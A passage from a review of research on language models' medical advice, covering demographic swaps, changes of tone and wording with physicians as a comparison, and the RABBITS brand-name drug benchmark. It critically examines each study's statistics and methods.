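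Aljohani and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases with urgency ratings from nurses. Lines about race or language then changed only 4.6% of its ratings. It still raised the urgency in every case when the added line said that the child was having a seizure, so it hadn't learned to ignore all added lines. Part of the improvement may come from the answer format, since this version scored the five possible ratings instead of writing a reply. The trained model also learned from nurses' decisions, which may contain biases that a swap test on the original model wouldn't reveal.

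### How results depend on the decision

Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases chosen to have little connection with the patient's background. They combined sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 32 ways. They ran every prompt 25 times, which let them separate differences between patients from variation between runs. The models gave very different results for different decisions.

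Changing the patient's background significantly altered the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group did consistently worse. In one emergency case, for example, the models ranked acid reflux lower and a blood clot in the lung higher for men. One of the largest shifts involved a patient with anxiety. Qwen included the correct diagnosis in its top three 98.3% of the time if the patient had only a primary school education, and 30.8% if they had been to university.

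Recommendations for imaging did not differ significantly, unlike in the studies by Zack and Omar. But the models recommended referral to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Most of the difference came from Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret the extra referrals as a way of refusing treatment, because hospitals in China may transfer patients who can't pay. In a US study, the same output might count as better access to specialists. We therefore can't tell from a difference in referrals which group is worse off without knowing what a referral means for the patient.

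Asking a model directly about groups can reveal associations that may not affect its advice. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity, all other conditions being equal. The models chose the child from a low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. Given a rural and an urban child, Western models tended to choose the rural one and Chinese models the urban one.

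These answers don't show that the models would treat the two children differently. The prompt drew attention to the one difference between the children, whereas a swapped vignette shows the model one patient at a time. Childhood obesity is also more common in some of these groups, so a model's answer could have reflected a population pattern even though the prompt told it to hold everything else equal.

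### Explicit labels and names

Most of these studies stated the patient's identity outright. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews also tested the stated sex and the first name separately, on DeepSeek and Gemini. When they changed only the stated sex and pronouns, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent than the man 1.57 times as often as the reverse. When they changed only the name, to another of the same sex and race, the ratio was nearly even (1.02). When they changed both, it was 2.15. The stated sex was enough to bias DeepSeek's ratings, and a matching name seems to have strengthened the effect.

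Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias arises only when name and sex change together, but their evidence is weak. Changing only the sex altered 19.2% of ratings, changing only the name altered 18.5%, and removing both altered 18.0%, compared with 11.7% for the full swap. The researchers ran the three extra tests through a different online service from the original ratings. The three rates are similar even though the edits were very different, which suggests that much of the change came from the switch of service.

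They also conclude that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias, because the model's ratio was 1.25 when they removed the patient's name and sex, and 1.00 when they also removed the age. But the ratio of 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, which could hardly have favored either sex. The ratio of 1.25 comes from comparing the edited text with the original, which still gave the name and sex. The drop therefore doesn't show that age had any effect.

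There is still little evidence on whether names and labels differ in their effect on medical advice. In their pain study, Young and Matthews found no significant racial bias with either names or labels, but the result for names is weaker evidence because models often don't link a first name to a race. They also cite work by Bouguettaya and colleagues on psychiatric cases, in which four models changed their treatment recommendations based on the patient's race, whether the case stated the race or only implied it.

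### Clear and ambiguous cases

A patient's identity can affect a model's answer more when the clinical facts don't point clearly to one answer. In the eating disorder study by McCalla and colleagues, race and sex made almost no difference in the textbook cases. In the vague cases, models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latine patients and 24.8% of white patients. All ten model configurations diagnosed it more often in Black patients than in white patients.

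The gap differs between men and women. Across all ten configurations, none of the 720 answers for white women gave a diagnosis of depression, while about half of the white men got one. Black men had lower odds of the diagnosis than white men (odds ratio 0.48). The whole excess among Black patients must therefore come from the women, and a rough calculation suggests that about nine in ten Black women got the diagnosis.

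Such complete agreement among models from five developers is unusual, and differences between the vignettes could have caused it. The paper's examples of vague wording include "seem preoccupied with monitoring intake", which suggests anorexia, and "denies preoccupation with food or weight", which suggests something else. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical wording was identical within each matched pair. If the wording differed between pairs in a way that correlated with race and sex, the difference would look like bias in their pooled analysis. They have published all the vignettes, so other researchers can check this.

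The prompt also required a single diagnosis. If a model gave depression and anorexia almost equal probability, a slight shift could change its answer from one to the other. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that this may have enlarged the effects, and suggest asking for several possible diagnoses with a level of confidence for each.

Aljohani and colleagues provide separate evidence that models rate clearer cases more consistently. They repeated their test on 245 training cases written in the style of the triage handbook, which are tidier than hospital records. Lines about race or language changed 26% of GPT-OSS-120B's ratings on these cases, compared with 53% on the hospital records. For one version of MedGemma, the share of ratings that moved by two levels or more fell from 30% to 3%, but another version was no more consistent than on the hospital records. The models may also have seen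 some of the handbook cases during their own training, which could make their ratings more stable regardless of clarity.

### Why the studies disagree

Some null results come from tests that could have detected only large effects. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, an early study, found that stating the patient's race made no difference to GPT-4's performance, but the study used only 45 vignettes. The null result in the pain study by Young and Matthews is stronger, because that study was precise enough to rule out all but small differences in pain ratings. A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product covered in a later section, also found no significant effect of race or gender.

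Some positive results come from comparisons with a case that has no demographic label, where adding any text could have changed the answer. None of the triage studies checked for this with Yang and colleagues' paraphrase baseline.

The prompt can also change the result. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step reduced the differences between groups. In EQUITRIAGE, a similar request raised DeepSeek's flip rate from 12.0% to 57.5%. With so many more changes, the gap between the sexes grew from 4.4 percentage points to about 8.6, even though the ratio of changes against women to changes against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35. The two studies' results may have differed because Lee's prompt included detailed triage guidelines, whereas the EQUITRIAGE prompt listed only a few steps.

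Young and Matthews got equally uneven results when they told models not to let demographics influence them. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, DeepSeek's barely changed, and GPT-4.1 Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. They attribute this rise to greater sensitivity to gender, but they didn't measure how often the new prompt produced different ratings for identical texts, so the increase could be mostly random variation.

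Counting how many studies report bias doesn't settle the disagreement. Young and Matthews cite a systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, to report that 93.7% of studies (15 of 16) found gender bias and 90.9% (10 of 11) found racial bias. The review covers very different kinds of evidence, including images of doctors from an image generator and tests of Spanish language models, and it counts a study as finding bias regardless of how large the effect is or which group it favors.

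The most consistent finding from the swaps is that models recommend more attention for patients with signs of social disadvantage. Describing a patient as homeless raised the recommended urgency of care or the odds of a mental health referral in the studies by Omar, Levartovsky and Aljohani, which used different sets of models and cases. Two of these studies share researchers and methods, so they aren't fully independent. The extra attention may also be unwelcome, as when a patient with bowel pain gets a mental health referral because of a label. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of care, since the models in Omar's study recommended more scans for patients with high incomes.

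In these studies, the effect of a patient's sex varied with the model and the complaint. DeepSeek and Gemini gave women with chest pain less urgent ratings, while three of Lee's models gave women more urgent ratings overall. The direction of the effect of race varied between models and between studies, except in the eating disorder results, which need checking. High flip rates like those of Nemotron and GPT-OSS-120B show that a model is too unstable to rely on for triage, but not that it treats one group worse. None of these swap studies tested the strongest models now available, so the size and direction of any bias in those models are unknown.

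## Changing tone and wording, with physicians as the comparison

Testers can be less sure that a message still describes the same case after rewording it than after swapping a pronoun. One published edit turned "I've developed a rash" into "I think I've developed a rash". A doctor could reasonably treat the second patient as less certain and ask for a photo first. To check whether an edit has changed the case, testers can give both versions to doctors. If the doctors' advice changes along with the model's, the edit may have altered the case, but if only the model's advice changes, the model is more likely to be at fault.

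In the MedPerturb study by Gourabathina and colleagues, medical students changed their recommendations more than the models did when a case was presented as an AI-written summary, possibly because the summary left out some of the facts.

### Nine edits to patients' messages

The rash example comes from Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They made nine kinds of edits to 61 messages from cancer patients and 147 forum posts. Four are also in MedPerturb: swapping the patient's sex, removing it, and making the language uncertain or colorful. The other five were turning periods into exclamation points, putting everything in capitals, putting everything in lowercase, inserting extra spaces, and adding random letters. The typos and spaces were meant to imitate patients with limited English or little computer experience, but few people make typos like "pastV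 feWw days".

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med each wrote a free-text reply to every message. The smaller Llama model extracted MedPerturb's three yes-or-no decisions from each reply: managing at home, coming in, and needing a test or other resource. The researchers counted how often a decision changed after an edit and, to allow for random variation, subtracted how often it changed when they reran the original message.

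The edits changed 5.4 to 12.9 percentage points more of the answers about managing at home than rerunning did. Colorful language had the largest effect, but it also added the most text.

MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, misreported this as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. The figure counts changes in both directions, and the paper gives the changes toward less care separately. If both figures are shares of all cases, as the definitions suggest, subtracting the changes toward less care from the total gives the changes toward more care.

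| Edit | Extra changes on managing at home (points) | Toward managing at home | Toward professional care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.93 | 6.52 | 6.41 |
| Uncertain language | 9.78 | 3.01 | 6.77 |
| Sex swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 2.67 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 6.05 |
| All lowercase | 5.97 | 5.16 | 0.81 |

Colorful language moved answers about equally in both directions, and typos mostly moved them toward more care. The margins of error are about 2 to 5 points, so the individual rows are uncertain. For the question of whether the patient should come in, the same subtraction gives a negative number for seven of the nine edits. Either those edits fairly consistently moved answers away from recommending a visit, or the two figures have different denominators and the last column of the table is wrong.

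Gourabathina and colleagues are more cautious than the news report. They write that they aimed to show that responses change, not that any particular change will reliably occur. The models' overall accuracy on the messages stayed the same, so other answers must have become correct to offset the new errors that reduced care.

The researchers also found that, after most edits, the models wrongly advised women against a visit more often than men. But the women and men were different patients and may have had different illnesses. The gaps were similar when the researchers removed the patient's sex and grouped patients by the sex each model guessed. The best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time. When GPT-4 guessed that a cancer patient was a woman, it never recommended urgent action, so its guesses may partly have reflected how serious the case seemed.

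In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Swapping the patient's sex and putting the text in lowercase each lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the plain vignettes, which is what one would expect if the models were reacting to almost any change. The average loss was 7.5 points for plain vignettes and between 6.9 and 7.6 for the three conversation-based formats, although the researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation.

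The researchers ran a check with random sampling turned off, but its results are difficult to interpret. They assumed that rerunning an unedited message would then change nothing, and they report that the edits changed 24% of recommendations. However, their table also lists 24% for the unedited baseline. Compared with that baseline, colorful language added only 1.5 percentage points on the question of managing at home.

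No clinician read the edited messages in this study, so it can't show whether adding "I think" changed the case clinically. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that follow-up work had found models to be fragile to changes that human clinicians tolerate.

### The benchmark with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity*, which the same group released in September 2026, is a much better test of that claim. Gourabathina and colleagues collected 1,954 cases from forum posts, cancer patients' messages, exam vignettes and tests of clinical judgment. Edited versions brought the total to 6,232 scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the edits, using the same four kinds of change to sex and tone as in the earlier study. The colorful edits were milder this time, with no capitals and at most two intensifiers per sentence. Only the forum posts and cancer messages got tone edits, since the other cases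 weren't in a patient's own words.

Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience made 7,356 annotations on 671 of the cases. Each annotation answered the same three yes-or-no questions as before. Three physicians read each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority verdict on the unedited case was the answer key for all its versions. Five models answered every scenario three times, and the researchers used each model's majority answer.

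Across all the unedited cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7%, slightly above the individual physicians' 90.5%. Colorful language lowered its score by 10.1 points. The forum posts allow the fairest comparison between edits because they received every edit. The table shows average accuracy on the 165 posts that physicians read.

| | Unedited | Sex swapped | Colorful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
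| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 78.2% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 72.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 70.3% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

Colorful language also lowered the physicians' score, but by half as much as it lowered GPT-4o's. Swapping the patient's sex lowered both scores by similar amounts, 5.4 points for GPT-4o and 4.4 for the physicians.

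Qwen lost 13 to 14 points with every type of edit, and DeepSeek lost 12 to 15. A sex swap may change only one letter, yet these models lost about as many points from it as from a change of tone. They may react to almost any change. GPT-4o may also have made other changes whenever it rewrote a post, such as tidying the layout. Asking GPT-4o to copy each post without changing anything, then testing the models on the copies, would help separate these explanations.

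The benchmark gives little sign that the stated sex itself has much effect on MedGemma's accuracy, though MedGemma is the one model with a consistent gap between women and men. On whether the patient should come in, it was 8.5 points less accurate for women, which the researchers call a female disadvantage. After the swap, accuracy was still 5.5 points lower for the patients who had originally been women, even though the text now described them as men. If the stated sex had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it, so most of the gap seems to come from the cases themselves.

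### Too much care, and sometimes too little

Gourabathina and colleagues separate errors that recommend unnecessary care ("overburden") from errors that could harm the patient, such as failing to recommend needed care. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and edits often made this worse. The researchers suggest this may be because developers train models to be helpful and harmless in general, without teaching them to weigh the downsides of extra care.

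Accuracy hides this problem because most of the patients did need to be seen. A model that told everyone to come in would be right about 85% of the time. Llama's accuracy on that question was 89.5%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on patients who needed a visit and patients who didn't, was 68.6%. These figures imply that Llama correctly identified only about four in ten of the patients who didn't need a visit.

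DeepSeek's errors were more dangerous. After GPT-4o removed references to the patient's sex, DeepSeek scored 59.5% on the same question, far below what it would have scored by telling every patient to come in. A rough calculation from its balanced accuracy suggests that it missed more than a third of the patients who needed to be seen.

The same kind of edit can lead models to recommend more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for a test or referral. All five models agreed when they saw the original message, but all five recommended a test or referral after GPT-4o made it more hesitant. Another patient had a week of painful, difficult swallowing during cancer treatment. The edited message mentioned "some difficulty swallowing" and asked if this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any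 tests, while the majority of physicians still recommended both.

### How far physicians can serve as the standard

The table above probably exaggerates the physicians' losses. On unedited cases, the researchers scored each physician against a majority vote that included that physician's own vote, which tends to raise the score. Different physicians read the edited versions, and their votes did not count toward the answer key.

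Suppose a share $p$ of physicians would answer "yes" to a case, and the edit has no effect on them. The chance that a panel of three has a "yes" majority is $m=p^3+3p^2(1-p)$. The expected scores are

$$\text{unedited}=1-p(1-p), \qquad \text{edited}=mp+(1-m)(1-p)$$

and the difference between them is $4p^2(1-p)^2$. If 90% of physicians would say "yes", the score falls from 91.0% to 87.8% without anyone reacting to the edit. The models' scores don't have this built-in fall, because the models don't vote. Physicians were therefore probably steadier than the table suggests, which strengthens the case that GPT-4o is more sensitive to tone than they are.

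The published figures for the physicians are inconsistent, however. On the unedited cases, the paper reports 92.7% agreement among physicians but a score of 90.5%. If 92.7% is the share of pairs who agreed, an individual physician should match the majority about 96% of the time, because a lone dissenter creates two disagreeing pairs but only one wrong answer. If it is the share of unanimous panels, the score should be even higher. If the agreement figure is right, physicians were clearly better than GPT-4o on these cases, but if the score is right, they disagreed with one another more than the paper indicates.

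When Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority stayed the same after the edit, the overall changes were +0.8 points for physicians, −3.6 for GPT-4o, −13.0 for Qwen and −14.2 for DeepSeek. The table shows the changes for each edit, using averages calculated from the paper's appendix.

| | Sex swapped | Sex removed | Colorful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
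| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −9.5 | −11.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.9 | −15.8 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |

(The main text gives DeepSeek's average loss on whether the patient should come in as 12.5 points. The appendix figures average 22.5, which also fits the overall loss of 14.2, so 12.5 is probably a misprint.)

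The physicians' +0.8 isn't evidence that they are stable, because the researchers chose these cases for the physicians' majority answer not changing. At least two of the three physicians therefore had to be right on both versions. If the researchers had kept only the cases where GPT-4o's answer stayed the same, GPT-4o would have looked perfectly stable. A fairer comparison would use one panel of physicians to choose the cases and another to measure human stability.

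The models' losses are more informative, because the researchers didn't select cases by how the models answered. Qwen's loss from colorful language was almost as large on these cases as on the full set. GPT-4o's loss fell from 10.1 points to 5.4, so nearly half of its full-set loss seems to have come from cases where the physicians' majority had also changed.

It isn't clear why the physicians' majority answer changed in those cases. On managing at home, it changed in 26.5% of cases after colorful language was added, but also in 23.0% after the patient's sex was swapped, which shouldn't have mattered. Different physicians read each version, so some of these changes may come from which physicians read the case. The researchers could have measured this effect by giving the unedited cases to a second panel.

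Neither the paper nor its appendices include any paraphrase baseline. The physicians' answers can't replace one. They show whether an edit probably altered the case, while a paraphrase shows whether any rewording would have had the same effect on the model. *Compared to What?* found that most of the effects in MedPerturb were no larger than the effects of harmless rewording, and the same could be true here. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that Qwen and DeepSeek, and to a lesser extent GPT-4o, give less stable advice than physicians when a message changes, but much weaker evidence that they respond to tone or sex in particular.

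GPT-4o wrote the edits and was also one of the models tested on them. It may interpret its own phrasing more easily than the other models do, and its imitation of an anxious patient may not match how anxious patients write. Using real messages in different styles would avoid both problems, but the medical facts would then differ too.

All five models are much weaker than the best ones available when the benchmark appeared, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models may be steadier, but these results can't show whether they are. Testers could find out by giving them the same scenarios, without paying physicians to read the cases again.

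## Swapping brand and generic drug names

A drug usually has one generic name and may have many brand names. The generic name, such as ibuprofen, identifies the active ingredient, and any manufacturer can use it. A brand name, such as Advil, belongs to one company. Unlike brand names, generic names often show which family a drug belongs to, because the World Health Organization assigns standard endings to families of related drugs. For example, a doctor can tell that an unfamiliar drug ending in "-cillin" is probably a kind of penicillin.

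Replacing a generic drug name with a brand name is a fairly clean edit, because a tester can confirm in a reference book that both names refer to the same ingredient. It also reflects how people talk, since patients often know a medicine by the name on the box, while exam questions mostly use generic names. But the two names aren't always interchangeable, because a brand may be sold only as a cream, contain a second ingredient, or cover only one of the drug's uses. Sildenafil, for example, is sold as Viagra for erectile dysfunction and as Revatio for high blood pressure in the lungs.

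### Building the RABBITS test

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built RABBITS, a dataset of such swaps. They extracted 2,271 generic names with 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US government database that links the different names for each drug. Two of the researchers then removed names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", because a program would otherwise have replaced those words wherever they appeared. That left 581 generic names and 4,297 brands.

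Two physicians found errors in the first automatic replacements in exam questions. Some of the brands were for animals, and others were creams when the patient was getting the drug intravenously. The program changed the combination drug "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" to "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", which is half brand and half generic. It also replaced the names of substances such as insulin and caffeine, which a question can mention without referring to a medicine.

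The team then had GPT-4o check that each brand's main ingredient matched its generic name and that the product was mainly for people. This check removed 1,247 brands. A second language model suggested brand names for the remaining generics, and a physician chose one brand for each generic, producing 525 pairs. The program repeated the replacements in the questions and the answer options, and two physicians removed any question that had become ambiguous or inconsistent.

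The finished test has 378 of the 1,271 MedQA questions the researchers started with and 348 of the 4,180 from MedMCQA. The MedQA questions contain 816 generic-to-brand replacements and the MedMCQA questions contain 626, or about two per question. Exam questions rarely use brand names, so the researchers found only 29 places to make the opposite swap and reported only the generic-to-brand results. Each drug has only one brand name in the test, so the results may depend partly on which names the physician chose.

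### How large the drop was

Gallifant and colleagues tested 23 models in June 2024. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points when brand names replaced generic ones. The table shows seven of the models and the average. The question counts are derived from the published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, generic names | Accuracy, brand names | Net change, MedQA | Net change, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
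| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 96.9% | −1 question | −2 questions |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −7 | −14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −9 | −23 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −9 | −40 |
| Qwen2-72B | 76.6% | 72.8% | −5 | −22 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +9 | +20 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −19 | −42 |
| Average of all 23 | 66.0% | 62.1% | −9 | −19 |

The average drop is therefore about 28 of the 726 questions. This is a net figure, and the paper doesn't report how many answers changed in total, so the smaller losses are hard to judge. In the exact McNemar test, a net loss of nine MedQA questions is significant only if no more than 17 answers switched between right and wrong. Llama-3-70B's loss of 40 MedMCQA questions is too large to be chance, however many answers switched.

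Accuracy fell for 20 of the 23 models on MedQA and for 21 on MedMCQA. All the models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent evidence. If the swap made a few dozen questions misleading or unusually hard, every model's score would fall. The physicians' review makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the drop in accuracy amounts to less than 4% of the questions.

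The abstract describes a consistent drop of 1–10%, but the full results are less consistent. Gemini 1 Pro and phi-1.5 improved, while GPT-3.5 and phi-1 lost less than half a point. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer and stronger model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored almost ten points higher than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper doesn't explain these scores, which could come from mislabeled results or a scoring error. These possible errors make it risky to compare the seven commercial models, which lost 1.6 points on average, with the 16 open ones, which lost 4.9.

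Gallifant and colleagues also conclude that larger open models are more sensitive to the swap. Meta's Llama models fit this pattern, since Llama-3-70B lost 6.9 points and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 6.1. But among Alibaba's Qwen2 models, the larger lost 3.8 points and the smaller lost 6.8. The weakest models also had little accuracy to lose. Phi-1 got 23.4% right with generic names, about what guessing among four options would give.

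No published study appears to have rerun RABBITS on models released since 2024. The four-point drop therefore describes models from mid-2024, and current ones may lose less. Gallifant and colleagues withheld the full set of edited questions to keep it out of training data and directed developers to an online leaderboard, which makes an independent rerun harder. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) used 3,680 product names from RABBITS for a different purpose, to test whether models could assign standard classification codes to drugs.

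### Whether contamination explains the drop

Gallifant and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test on matching brand names to generic names, and the larger models scored over 97%. They therefore doubt that the models simply didn't know the brand names. They suggest that the models may have memorized exam questions during training, so that a question with a changed drug name no longer matches the memorized version.

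They looked for evidence of memorization by searching Dolma, an open collection of training text with about 3 trillion tokens, for eight-token sequences from each test question. They reported contamination of 99.2% for MedQA and 34.1% for MedMCQA. If memorization caused the drop, scores should have fallen more on MedQA. But they fell by an average of 2.4 points on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA.

Gallifant and colleagues say that the difference in contamination probably explains why scores fell more on MedMCQA. This could be true if a model can still recognize a long memorized case after two of its words change, so that memorization protects its score. But they also suggest that contamination may make the models fragile. If contamination can explain both a large drop and a small one, neither result is evidence for it.

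The contamination figures may also be too high. MedQA cases are long and full of stock phrases, such as "comes to the emergency department because of chest pain". An eight-token sequence from such a phrase could match many texts unrelated to the exam. The paper doesn't say how much of a question had to match. If one sequence was enough, a long MedQA case was much more likely to match by accident than a one-line MedMCQA question.

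The researchers also tested a version of OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma. Its MedQA score was 31.2% and did not fall after the swap, while its MedMCQA score fell from 40.9% to 37.9%. They take this as support for their explanation. But guessing gives 25% on MedQA, and a model that had memorized nearly all the questions and answers should have scored far above 31.2%. A simpler explanation is that OLMo had learned so little of what MedQA tests that its score had almost no room to fall.

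The best evidence for memorization comes from models that other developers had trained further for medical use. Two such versions of Llama-3-8B, both near the top of a medical leaderboard, scored 80% and 85% with generic names but 66% and 70% with brand names, drops of 14 and 15 points. The original model dropped 7 points, to 53%. The two versions' higher starting scores don't explain their larger drops, since Llama-3-70B started at 77% and also lost 7 points. The extra training had probably tied some answers to the exact wording of exam questions. Even so, with brand names the two versions kept about two-thirds of what they had gained from the training.

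A more direct test, which the paper does not report, would compare contaminated and uncontaminated questions within MedMCQA. If memorization causes the drop in accuracy, the contaminated third should account for most of the correct answers lost after the swap.

### Other explanations for the drop

A model that matches 97% of names may still fail to recognize enough of them to matter. Suppose it recognizes each brand name with a probability of 97%, and each question contains two. The chance that it recognizes both is

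$$0.97^2 \approx 0.94$$

so about 43 of the 726 questions would contain at least one unfamiliar name. The average model had a net loss of 28. An unfamiliar name won't always cost the model the answer, but a small gap in its knowledge could still explain much of the drop. Multiple-choice matching is also easier than using a name in a medical question, because a model can eliminate the wrong options.

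Brand names are much rarer than generic names in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. These counts seem to cover a much longer list of brands, before a physician chose one for each drug, so the difference was probably smaller for the brands in the final test. A model may have seen a rare brand often enough to match it with its generic name, but not often enough to connect it with the drug's side effects. Rare names also tend to break into more tokens, which could make them harder to process. Gallifant and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

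Differences between the two benchmarks could explain why scores fell more on MedMCQA. In a long MedQA case, a drug may be one item on a list of the patient's medicines, and the symptoms may be enough to give the answer. Many MedMCQA questions ask about a drug directly, so its name provides most of the information. MedMCQA also comes from Indian exams, while the brand names come from a US database, so the two would rarely have appeared together in training data.

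A brand name can also suggest the wrong use. Replacing "sildenafil" with "Viagra" in a question about high blood pressure in the lungs would keep the same ingredient but suggest erectile dysfunction. A physician might accept the edited question as correct even though it had become harder.

RABBITS also has no paraphrase baseline. A fair one would replace another medical term in each question with an equally rare synonym. Replacing brand names with generic ones would also help to separate the explanations, because it should lower accuracy if models rely on memorized wording but raise it if rare names are the problem. RABBITS has only 29 such replacements, which are too few to tell.

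### Guessing from the end of a name

Swapping "ampicillin" for a brand name also removes the "-cillin" ending, which the model may have been relying on. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models use these endings by inventing drug names in *What's in a Name?* They took 655 standard name parts, mostly endings, from an American Medical Association list and attached them to made-up beginnings to form names such as "dimicillin". For comparison, they also used real drug names and completely made-up ones such as "dimiglimto".

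Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, chose among four descriptions of each name: one that fit the name's ending, two of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The models chose the description that fit the ending much more often for the invented drugs than for the nonsense words, and larger models tended to do so more than smaller ones. Some models treated "tablecillin", an everyday word with a drug ending, as a plausible medicine.

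The researchers also asked whether each drug was effective for a particular condition. Two medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, often accepted even the nonsense words as real drugs. Most answers that accepted a false name expressed no uncertainty. Asking the models to reason first made them more likely to reject invented drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

Guessing a drug's family from its ending is often sensible, since the endings are meant to show the family. A doctor who saw "dimicillin" might also think of penicillin. But a careful doctor would check whether the drug existed or the name was a misspelling before discussing treatment.

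Mo and colleagues then measured how much models rely on the endings of real names. For each drug, they compared four versions and recorded the probability $p$ that the model gave to the correct description. Here $R$ stands for a real part and $N$ for a nonsense part, with the beginning (the stem) written first. For ampicillin, $p_{RR}$ is the probability for the real name and $p_{NR}$ the probability for a name like "dimicillin". The scores are

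$$\text{ending}=\frac{p_{NR}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}, \qquad \text{stem}=\frac{p_{RN}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}$$

$$\text{whole name}=\frac{p_{RR}-p_{NR}-p_{RN}+p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}$$

and they add up to 1. Suppose the probability is 90% for the real name, 70% with only the real ending, 20% with only the real stem and 10% for nonsense. The ending score is $60/80=0.75$, and the other two are $10/80=0.125$ each. In this example, three-quarters of what the model seems to know about the drug comes from its ending. The researchers averaged the scores over ten nonsense versions of each name.

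They calculated the scores for 653 drugs in three models of about 7 billion parameters each, and sorted the drugs by which score was clearly highest. They classified a drug as having no signal if a model's probability for the real name wasn't reliably higher than for nonsense.

| Model | Ending | Whole name | Stem | No clear winner | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
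| Qwen2.5 7B | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Meditron3 7B | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |

The name's ending was the main source of signal for 18% to 32% of all the drugs, and for about half of the drugs the model could reliably tell from nonsense. In each model, the largest group was the drugs with no signal. So these small models often used endings, but even more often they barely recognized the drug.

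Relying on the ending worked well when OLMo only had to choose the right description. It gave the correct description the highest probability 86.6% of the time for drugs it recognized by their endings, and 88.2% for those it recognized by the whole name. The shortcut fails when drugs with the same ending differ. For example, when asked about the antihistamine antazoline, OLMo described how the decongestant naphazoline works. Mo and colleagues also calculated the scores for the question about whether a drug was effective, using the probability of "yes" instead of that of the correct description. Antazoline's ending score on that question was 2.27. A score above 1 means that putting the real ending on a nonsense stem raised the probability of "yes" by more than the real name did.

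The models' explanations rarely revealed the shortcut. Mo and colleagues asked the three models to explain their answers that depended on the name's ending, covering 70 real drugs, and at most three explanations per model mentioned the ending. A doctor reading these explanations would have been unlikely to notice that the model was guessing from the name.

In OLMo, ending scores were somewhat higher for drugs that appeared less often in its training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). The way a name split into tokens was not significantly related to its ending score in any of the three models. Tokenization could still explain the RABBITS results, because Mo and colleagues didn't test brand names.

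If losing informative name endings contributed to the drop in RABBITS, accuracy should have fallen most on questions where the generic name had such an ending and the brand name didn't. Researchers with the RABBITS questions could check this by sorting them by the ending of the original drug name.

Models can also take names too literally. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about 220 traditional Chinese medicines, whose names can be misleading (New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow). The models often guessed ingredients from the name or defaulted to common herbs. One listed licorice for 153 of the 220 medicines, although only 55 contain it. When asked whether a list of ingredients was correct, the models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Giving a model relevant entries from the official Chinese drug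 reference raised accuracy to 82%. Looking up brand names in a database such as RxNorm might help in the same way.

### Knowing two names without using the connection

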